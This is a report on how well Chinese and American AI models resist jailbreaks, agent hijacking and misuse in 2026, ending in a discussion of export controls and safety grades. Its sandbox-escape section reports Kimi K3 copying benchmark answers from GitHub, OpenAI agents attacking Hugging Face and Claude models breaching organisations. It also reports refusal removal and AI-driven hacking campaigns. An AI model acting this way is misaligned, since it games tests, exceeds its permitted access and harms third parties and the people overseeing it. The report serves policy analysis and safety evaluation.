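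A good result against known attacks can also be misleading. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it resisted hijacking attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor. The attacks' success rate rose sharply once CAISI developed new ones for that model. GLM-5.2's clean record against the 31 public attacks may mislead in the same way, and the tailored attacks are the better test of its safeguards.

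### Kimi K3 and offensive hacking

CAISI's first evaluation of a Moonshot model contained little about safeguards against misuse and reported no jailbreak or hijacking results. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and measured political censorship. It found the model only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

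Kimi K3 received more scrutiny because it was far more capable. A week after the model's release in July 2026, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with UK AISI of its hacking ability. They tested it on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and on the same 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI used to test GLM-5.2.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
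| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control over what the target runs | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 made progress on many ExploitBench tasks but achieved *arbitrary code execution* on none of the 41. Arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's most serious outcome, lets an attacker run any program on the target, so its absence is the most reassuring result for defenders.

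Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had made sure there was a route through it.

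Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks or carry out offensive operations during the assessment. As with GLM-5.2, this finding alone does not distinguish Chinese from American models. CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and those models then did the same kind of work more successfully. In practice, the models differ after release because the American companies turn on filters that may block such work, while anyone can run Kimi K3 without a filter. A criminal can therefore avoid the filters by using Kimi K3, but it is less capable than the American models.

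The joint assessment was also preliminary. Problems with hosting such a large model limited the number of tests, and the testers estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. By late October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was reporting measures to curb cyber offence in Kimi, so the July result may not describe Moonshot's later models.

### Nationality, open weights, age or money

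DeepSeek's poor results on safeguard tests in 2025 have at least four possible explanations: the company is Chinese, its models have open weights, some of those models were older than their American rivals, and it has much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic. The cause matters for policy, because if it is open weights, an American open model would pose the same problem, but if it is a lack of money or attention, a Chinese company could fix the problem.

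A model's age explains little about the strength of its safeguards. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4. DeepSeek's V3.1 came out that August and was more capable, but CAISI found R1-0528 more secure. The jailbreaks of V4 Pro a year later confirm that DeepSeek's protections did not simply improve with time.

The best test of whether open weights explain DeepSeek's weaker resistance to jailbreaks would be gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025. CAISI included it in its DeepSeek evaluation, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American reference models. If Ticong's range of 5–12% includes gpt-oss, then an American open-weight model resisted the jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did, and openness cannot account for the gap. Hartford asserts that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives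 no measurements.

Other tests put gpt-oss in between. In Cisco's *How Safe Are gpt-oss-safeguard Models*, gpt-oss-120b resisted single harmful prompts relatively well. But Cisco concluded that no open-weight model gives adequate protection over a longer conversation unless whoever runs it adds further controls. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

This view rests partly on *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), in which Cisco researchers tested eight open-weight models from American, Chinese and French developers. They compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over several, where the attacker can rephrase a request or approach it gradually. The longer attacks succeeded up to ten times as often. Success rates ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 93% for the French model Mistral Large-2, so weak protection is not peculiar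 to China. Gemma-3-1B-IT is very small, and its result may not apply to large models.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude with three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek, and Nemotron from the American chip company Nvidia. Kimi and Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Claude on public benchmarks. Claude, Kimi and Nemotron each refused 96–99% of HarmBench prompts and resisted every stored jailbreak that Ubicloud took from another public collection. Ubicloud warns that developers have trained heavily against these benchmarks, so near-perfect scores do not mean the models are equally safe against new attacks. Still, DeepSeek was the only model that did notably worse, even though its developer had access to the same public tests.

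Models from one developer can differ as much as models from different countries. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for harder reasoning. Without a jailbreak, V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests and Speciale to 11.7%. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 9.6% and 45.3%. Both models come from the same company and have open weights, so the difference must come mainly from how DeepSeek trained them. This pattern fits Remler's observation that refusal rates at Tencent and ByteDance collapsed when those companies moved to models that reason step by step.

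Budget also seems unlikely to be the full explanation for these results. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 appeared more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models in the assessment, including one from DeepSeek. Rhodium Group's estimate for DeepSeek is about $500 million a year. Revenue is a crude measure of what a company spends on safety, but a small Chinese laboratory can evidently build a well-protected model.

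For agent hijacking, the ranking of models changes with the type of attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested six categories of attacks on the way agents use resources, changing only the model and keeping the agent software, tools and settings the same. Attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The differences are small, and the paper treats the weakness as a general one in how agents work. These results don't refute CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to hijack, since the attacks and models were different, but they do show that CAISI's factor of 12 does not apply to Chinese agents in general.

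Taken together, the tests suggest that a model's safeguards depend more on its developer and the developer's training choices than on its country. One result does differ by country: every Chinese model in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But the American models were all closed and had their filters on. To isolate the effect of nationality, CAISI would have to compare an American and a Chinese open-weight model of similar age and ability, with no filters on either.

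For open models, resistance to hijacking matters more than resistance to jailbreaks. Someone who wants to misuse downloaded weights can remove the trained refusals, so jailbreak resistance delays that person only briefly. A company that runs an agent on a Chinese model has no reason to weaken its resistance to hijacking, so the developer's training continues to protect the user after release. In this respect, a model like GLM-5.2 is a real improvement on R1.

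### Honesty and loss of control

Most of these tests concern people misusing a model or attacking its users, not loss of control. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks both kinds of risk in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform.

Concordia's first report covered models from 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, only 40% of the models scored above 80 points on safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models stayed above 80 in every test. Concordia has no obvious reason to favor American companies, so this is useful support for the second premise. But the other developers whose models fell short of that standard included American companies such as Google.

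Concordia also used MASK, an honesty benchmark. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss-of-control risk because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 points, and 30% scored below 50.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that in the first quarter of the year safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both trends cover the whole industry, so they don't show that Chinese models are falling further behind. But they suggest that better refusals in a model such as GLM-5.2 don't guarantee progress on loss of control.

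### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, models from both countries got out of *sandboxes*, isolated computer systems that testers had built so the models could work without affecting anything outside.

In the Chinese case, the American firm Frontier Security said on 6 August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox during a test of its defensive security skills. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* explains that Frontier Security ran the test, using benchmark software from UK AISI. Early reports linked the sandbox to the British government, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) said UK AISI had developed it.

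According to Frontier Security, the sandbox should have cut Kimi K3 off from the internet but was misconfigured. The model reached the code-sharing site GitHub, found the benchmark's reference solutions and used them to answer the test. It did not hack any outside website or service.

*Chinese AI Model Moonshot Kimi K3 Also Escaped Its Testing Environment* (Moon, 2026) attributes Kimi K3's exit from its test environment to loopholes in that environment, but Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model. He said in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) that Kimi K3 lacked the necessary guardrails, which "makes this a very good hacking model". Moonshot and UK AISI had not commented when that article appeared.

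Both sides are partly right. The configuration made the exit possible, and Singer himself said that the model had exploited no unknown software flaw. He called its behaviour "specification gaming", satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. That is a fault in the model, since a better-behaved one would have solved the problem or reported the gap. But copying an answer from the internet is weak evidence of hacking ability. The joint British and American assessment is much better evidence, and it found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models.

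The American incidents did more harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also reported an incident.

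Business Standard points out, however, that the American models were either unreleased or running with safeguards that their developers had lowered for the test, whereas Moonshot had already published Kimi K3. Any tendency to get around restrictions was therefore already present in a model that anyone could run. The incidents are also a poor comparison of safeguards, because tests of American models with lowered protections don't show how the protected versions would have behaved.

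American models had also cheated in earlier tests. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, Alibaba's QwQ or the Anthropic models in the review.

Counts of security incidents partly reflect how often companies run dangerous tests and whether they disclose the failures. StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*, a Romanian report that draws on TechCrunch, mentions a public tally that would make American models look worse, with seven incidents each for Anthropic and OpenAI and one for Meta. But those three companies reported breaches involving their own models, while the news about Kimi K3 came from an outside firm.

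## Open weights and the limits of built-in safeguards

Safeguard tests measure a model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can change the model, so its test results apply only to the version the developer released. Since most of the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are not, part of the danger Americans attribute to Chinese AI may come from open models in general. In the autumn of 2026, China's government and several Chinese developers moved to limit what leaves the country.

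### What publication changes

A company that hosts its model can close accounts, keep logs for investigators and add a filter soon after it learns of a new jailbreak. It can't do any of this when a copy runs on someone else's computer, where the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Further training can remove an open model's refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Before OpenAI published the weights of its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to comply with dangerous requests. The copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Many users don't need to do this training themselves, because hobbyists share versions of popular open models with the refusals already removed.

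Retraining removes refusals so effectively because a model that refuses a question usually still contains the information needed to answer it. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who wants the missing ability must then find the material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money than removing a refusal.

Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. If testers find a serious flaw in a hosted model, the company can withdraw the model the same day. After an open release, the company can only publish a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

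The largest open models are expensive to run. TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers, had recorded no incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 and believed hackers could not afford it, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Cost will become less of an obstacle as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model can help someone do harm, and so can a search engine. A better question for a decision about publishing weights is how much harm the release adds. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, software and published information:

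marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a closed model goes on sale in January and an open model matches it in July, a gap within the range that UK AISI estimated for hacking ability. The open model's release makes little difference to paying customers, who have already had the capability for six months, but it does make a difference to people whom the closed model's provider would have stopped.

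Better safeguards on closed models raise the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open model. In a hypothetical example, 100 criminals could carry out an attack with a model of this quality. The closed model's provider stops 80 of them with filters and account checks, but 30 of those 80 could manage with an older open model, so the July release enables 50 more criminals. If the provider had stopped only 30, and 20 of those could have used the older open model, the release would enable just ten more.

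The harm from an open release also depends on its timing. If another company would have published an equally good model in September, the July release only brings the extra attacks forward by two months. Defenders also had from January to July to find weaknesses with the closed model, and attackers can't use weaknesses that defenders have already repaired.

Defenders can prepare this way only if they have access to the closed model. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson. An open model that matched Mythos Preview would give a rare ability to anyone with enough hardware, so its marginal risk could be large even if it were released a year later.

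When risk is measured against models already available, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what its rivals have published, while the total risk grows with every release. OpenAI made this comparison before it published gpt-oss and found that a copy trained to be harmful was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models, some of them Chinese. A regulator could account for the cumulative increase by comparing every new release with the models available on one fixed date.

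### China or openness

American and European developers also publish weights, including OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Nvidia (Nemotron) and the French company Mistral, which has published several large models. Users can retrain any of these models, and the developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The Cisco and Ubicloud comparisons also showed that test results don't divide neatly by country.

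Chinese open models still deserve more attention for now because the strongest are ahead of their American counterparts. Publishing a weak model adds almost no risk when a stronger one is already public. A policy based on marginal risk would therefore require closer scrutiny of Kimi K3.1 Pro than of gpt-oss, and the same scrutiny of an equally capable American open model.

A developer's nationality matters mainly before a model's weights are published, because American officials have more ways to influence an American company's decision to release them than a Chinese company's. After publication, the weights are equally hard to control, whoever made them.

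### The case for publishing weights

Chinese open models have gained users abroad through low prices and improving quality. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba's Qwen is among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families, and The Straits Times notes that Z.ai offers its products through Amazon's cloud service. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and another may run one copy for thousands of customers. But businesses in several countries now depend on these models enough to worry about losing access to future versions.

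Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that such businesses gain control over where the model runs, what happens to their data and how much they spend. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to Alibaba or to an American company. This also reduces one of the risks that worry American officials, because a Chinese developer can't hand over data it never receives. The model may still give slanted answers or follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

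Outsiders can inspect open models more thoroughly than hosted ones. CAISI could trace the political slant of DeepSeek's R1 to the weights because it ran the model on its own machines. Researchers can also look inside a model while it works and repeat each other's tests on the same version. But Shivam points out that open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, and without that data it is harder to explain why a model behaves as it does.

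Open models can also help defenders who cannot afford the best closed ones. A small software company can check its code with a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which UK AISI estimated would cost a small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.5 costs on the same hacking tasks. Attackers benefit too, and they may act faster, because a defender has to fix a weakness and then get customers to install the fix.

Finally, openness reduces dependence on a few companies and governments. The American controls on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 showed foreign customers that a government can interrupt access to a hosted model. Nobody can do that to a model already running on a customer's own servers, which makes it more dependable, although the same permanence makes an open release dangerous in the wrong hands.

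### The attacks that used DeepSeek

The most prominent case of misuse came to light on 29 October 2026, when the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda and links it to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

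The hackers used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX's main parts as a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points. The agents did the work in between and tried another route when one failed. They used familiar methods. Against a Greek government body, for example, they used login keys from 2022 that the organisation had probably never replaced.

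AI mainly added speed and breadth. A CrowdStrike executive said a person typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). CrowdStrike concluded in its report that one operator could probably attack more targets at once, with a wider range of techniques, than is feasible by hand (quoted in National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 2026).

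It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the higher number.

The published findings also do not show how the hackers ran DeepSeek. If they downloaded the weights, nobody outside the group could have watched or stopped them. If they used DeepSeek's hosted service, the company could have noticed a customer attacking foreign ministries and closed the account. The case would then be evidence of poor monitoring, and keeping the weights private would not have prevented it. Use of the hosted service is plausible, since FAR.AI's jailbreaks of V4 Pro worked there.

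The marginal risk is smaller than the number of targets suggests. According to its documentation, ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chinese hackers have misused American models in other cases. NDTV reports that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and that a seller of hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Without DeepSeek, Vapor Panda might have tried an American model, though it would have been more likely to be refused and to lose its account.

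TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told reporters that hackers want Western models but find their protections much harder to get around. He said they prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and refuses few requests. TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI, though it could not always identify the model. These findings support the second premise for DeepSeek. They are weaker evidence about Chinese developers as a group, since TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3.

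ARTEX also shows how hard it is to take back something that people have copied. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the day before Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for 17 of the AI technologies and could not export the other six, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

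The licence requirement would cover a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure of capability at the time of export.

The first threshold would not affect any current model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. As of October, four Chinese models exceeded the second threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. More will follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could stay below the second threshold by building a smaller, perhaps lower-quality model.

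The third test is much vaguer. The draft refers to rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms, without naming any. The rankings may concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. A modest model could need a licence because it is popular or because it is one of the ten safest. Rankings also change quickly, so a developer might not know until shortly before release whether the test applies.

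Under the draft changes to China's technology export catalogue, how a model leaves the country matters as much as its size. The commerce ministry distinguishes several cases in its answers to questions about the draft, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a covered model or technology goes abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through a website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
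| The developer puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| The technology is already public through open release or academic papers | No export licence |
| The developer publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer deploys it on other infrastructure abroad | Ordinary licence |

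The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that finds software weaknesses would need only a licence, as the American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. The distinction makes sense in principle because defenders also need to find weaknesses, but the two abilities are hard to separate in a general-purpose model.

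Under the draft, publishing a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence, while delivering the same model to one foreign company's servers could require an ordinary licence. This is odd for a measure against misuse, because open publication gives the model to everyone, including criminals. The arrangement makes more sense as protection for Chinese technology, and ChinaTalk places the controls on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The ban on malicious-code tools better fits the ministry's stated concern about misuse.

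Even if licences were automatic, the government would learn of a release before it happened, and officials could use that notice to ask for changes or a delay. According to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

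### What is already in force

The licence requirements and bans in Announcement No. 48 are still proposals, but a duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The commerce ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. They say registration lets the ministry see what is leaving the country and guard against risks before the rules are final, but they stress that it is not the same as permission.

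Registration has not stopped open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and licences for foreign use. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the model's weights on 5 November, although at 2.8 trillion parameters it is well above the proposed threshold.

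The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was unsettled which technologies the controls would cover and which activities companies would have to register. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. The law firm may have written the text earlier, so this is only moderate evidence that the ministries had not adopted a final version by 3 December.

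### Chinese developers cut back hacking ability

Several companies changed their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were less capable of offensive hacking and better at defence.

| Developer | Model | Step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Did not publish the weights of the full version |
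| Tencent | Hy4, November | Reduced hacking functions before release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Reduced hacking functions |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | Reviewed security and warned organisations about weaknesses before publishing the weights |

The draft probably reinforced a change that had already begun. Z.ai took its precautions two months before the announcement, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only eight days after it, which left little time to retrain and test a large model. The companies had other reasons to act. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm through hacking, and later through biology. Alibaba may have wanted to protect its revenue from rival cloud companies.

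It is hard to tell how much the cuts achieved, because Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after them. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) attributes its information about Kimi K3.1 Pro to the South China Morning Post. Moonshot's own ExploitBench score for that model was more than twice what CAISI had measured for Kimi K3. Different settings may explain part of the rise, or Moonshot may have tested a version without the cuts. Moonshot may also have removed some specific functions while the model's general programming skill, and with it the ability to exploit software flaws, kept improving. An independent test of the published weights could settle the question.

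If Tencent and Moonshot only trained their models to refuse more often, users of the open versions could undo that training. The safeguard would last longer if the companies left material on offensive hacking out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called that approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but said that no current method removes a model's risks completely. A well-funded hacking group could collect its own examples of attacks and train an open model on them.

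## Safety practice and regulation in China

The second premise, that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, also depends on what developers do before a release and what the Chinese state requires of them. On the published evidence, the Chinese companies outside reviewers graded in 2026 do much less on safety than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI. China's government supervises public AI services closely, but its binding rules deal mainly with content, data and user protection. Most of what it has published about weapons and loss of control is non-binding guidance.

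### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six domains. They judged the companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score averages their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

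| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
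| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies' scores average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies' average 0.74, which supports the second premise. But the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores is about twice the gap between those averages. xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the French company Mistral came last. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

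The Chinese companies' best scores were in current harms, the domain that includes benchmark tests of how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this domain and above Meta. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and outside testing before release. So a Chinese model may refuse most harmful requests even though its developer has shown little evidence of checking whether it could help someone build a weapon.

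Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It credited Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese companies and having some procedures for handling incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. It credited Alibaba with dividing safety work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team, and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It listed no progress for DeepSeek.

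### How far to trust the index

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Reviewers may have missed their unpublished safety work. This probably explains little of the gap, because Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba Cloud.

Some indicators favor companies that work within Western institutions. For information sharing, the reviewers considered whether a company reports to the G7's process for advanced AI, follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and took part in the institute's own survey. A Chinese company might do careful safety work but have no reason to join a G7 process. Another indicator covers protection against further training that removes safeguards, which a company can provide for a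 model it hosts but hardly for one that anyone can download. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own controls.

Axios notes that several of the seven reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action against catastrophic risk, so the panel also had a point of view. It was not entirely Western, since one member, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. A more serious weakness is that all three Chinese companies received almost the same recommendations, partly word for word, which suggests that the reviewers had little information about how the companies differ.

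These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they hardly affect the finding about frameworks, because anyone can check whether a company has published a policy on dangerous capabilities, however much weight reviewers give it.

The index also covers only three Chinese developers, leaving out ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its evidence predates several changes in the second half of 2026.

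### American companies retreat from promises to pause

A published framework is less useful if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its policy.

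Company leaders also have a lot of discretion. At OpenAI, they can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not determine whether any internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow down or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But no company offered to stop first, and their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time, on the same terms and in a way that others could verify.

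This narrows the difference between the two countries. If an American developer will stop only when its Chinese rivals stop, its framework gives little protection in the situation that matters most. A published framework still has some value, because outsiders can see what a company tests for and notice when it lowers its standards. The reviewers could criticise the American companies for breaking their word only because those companies had made specific public promises.

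### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the text closely follows the commitments that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies repeated the Chinese commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not take part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents.

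The record on keeping such promises is poor. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework. In the autumn of 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance as patchy worldwide and wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Z.ai, one of those signatories, still had no published framework in June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had signed the Chinese commitments, had none either. They may have kept other parts of those commitments, such as testing their models internally, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

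The most detailed Chinese framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It sets out a process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable models. The two organizations also published an analysis of the dangers of various Chinese and foreign models, including risks to which Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention, such as strategic deception and help with biological or chemical weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with software from UK AISI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the risks covered and the methods used had become more similar to those in American and British work.

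Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework shows that a Chinese developer can do the kind of work the Future of Life Institute looked for. But the laboratory develops none of the leading Chinese models, and it can't make commitments for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Commercial developers describe their own practices in more general terms. DeepSeek says that it assesses safety and attacks its own models throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The company advises people who run agents to limit what those agents can do and to require a person's approval for important actions. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. None of these descriptions names a capability that would lead the company to withhold a model. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek V4 Pro worked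 almost every time, which shows that internal testing doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

### Signs of change in late 2026

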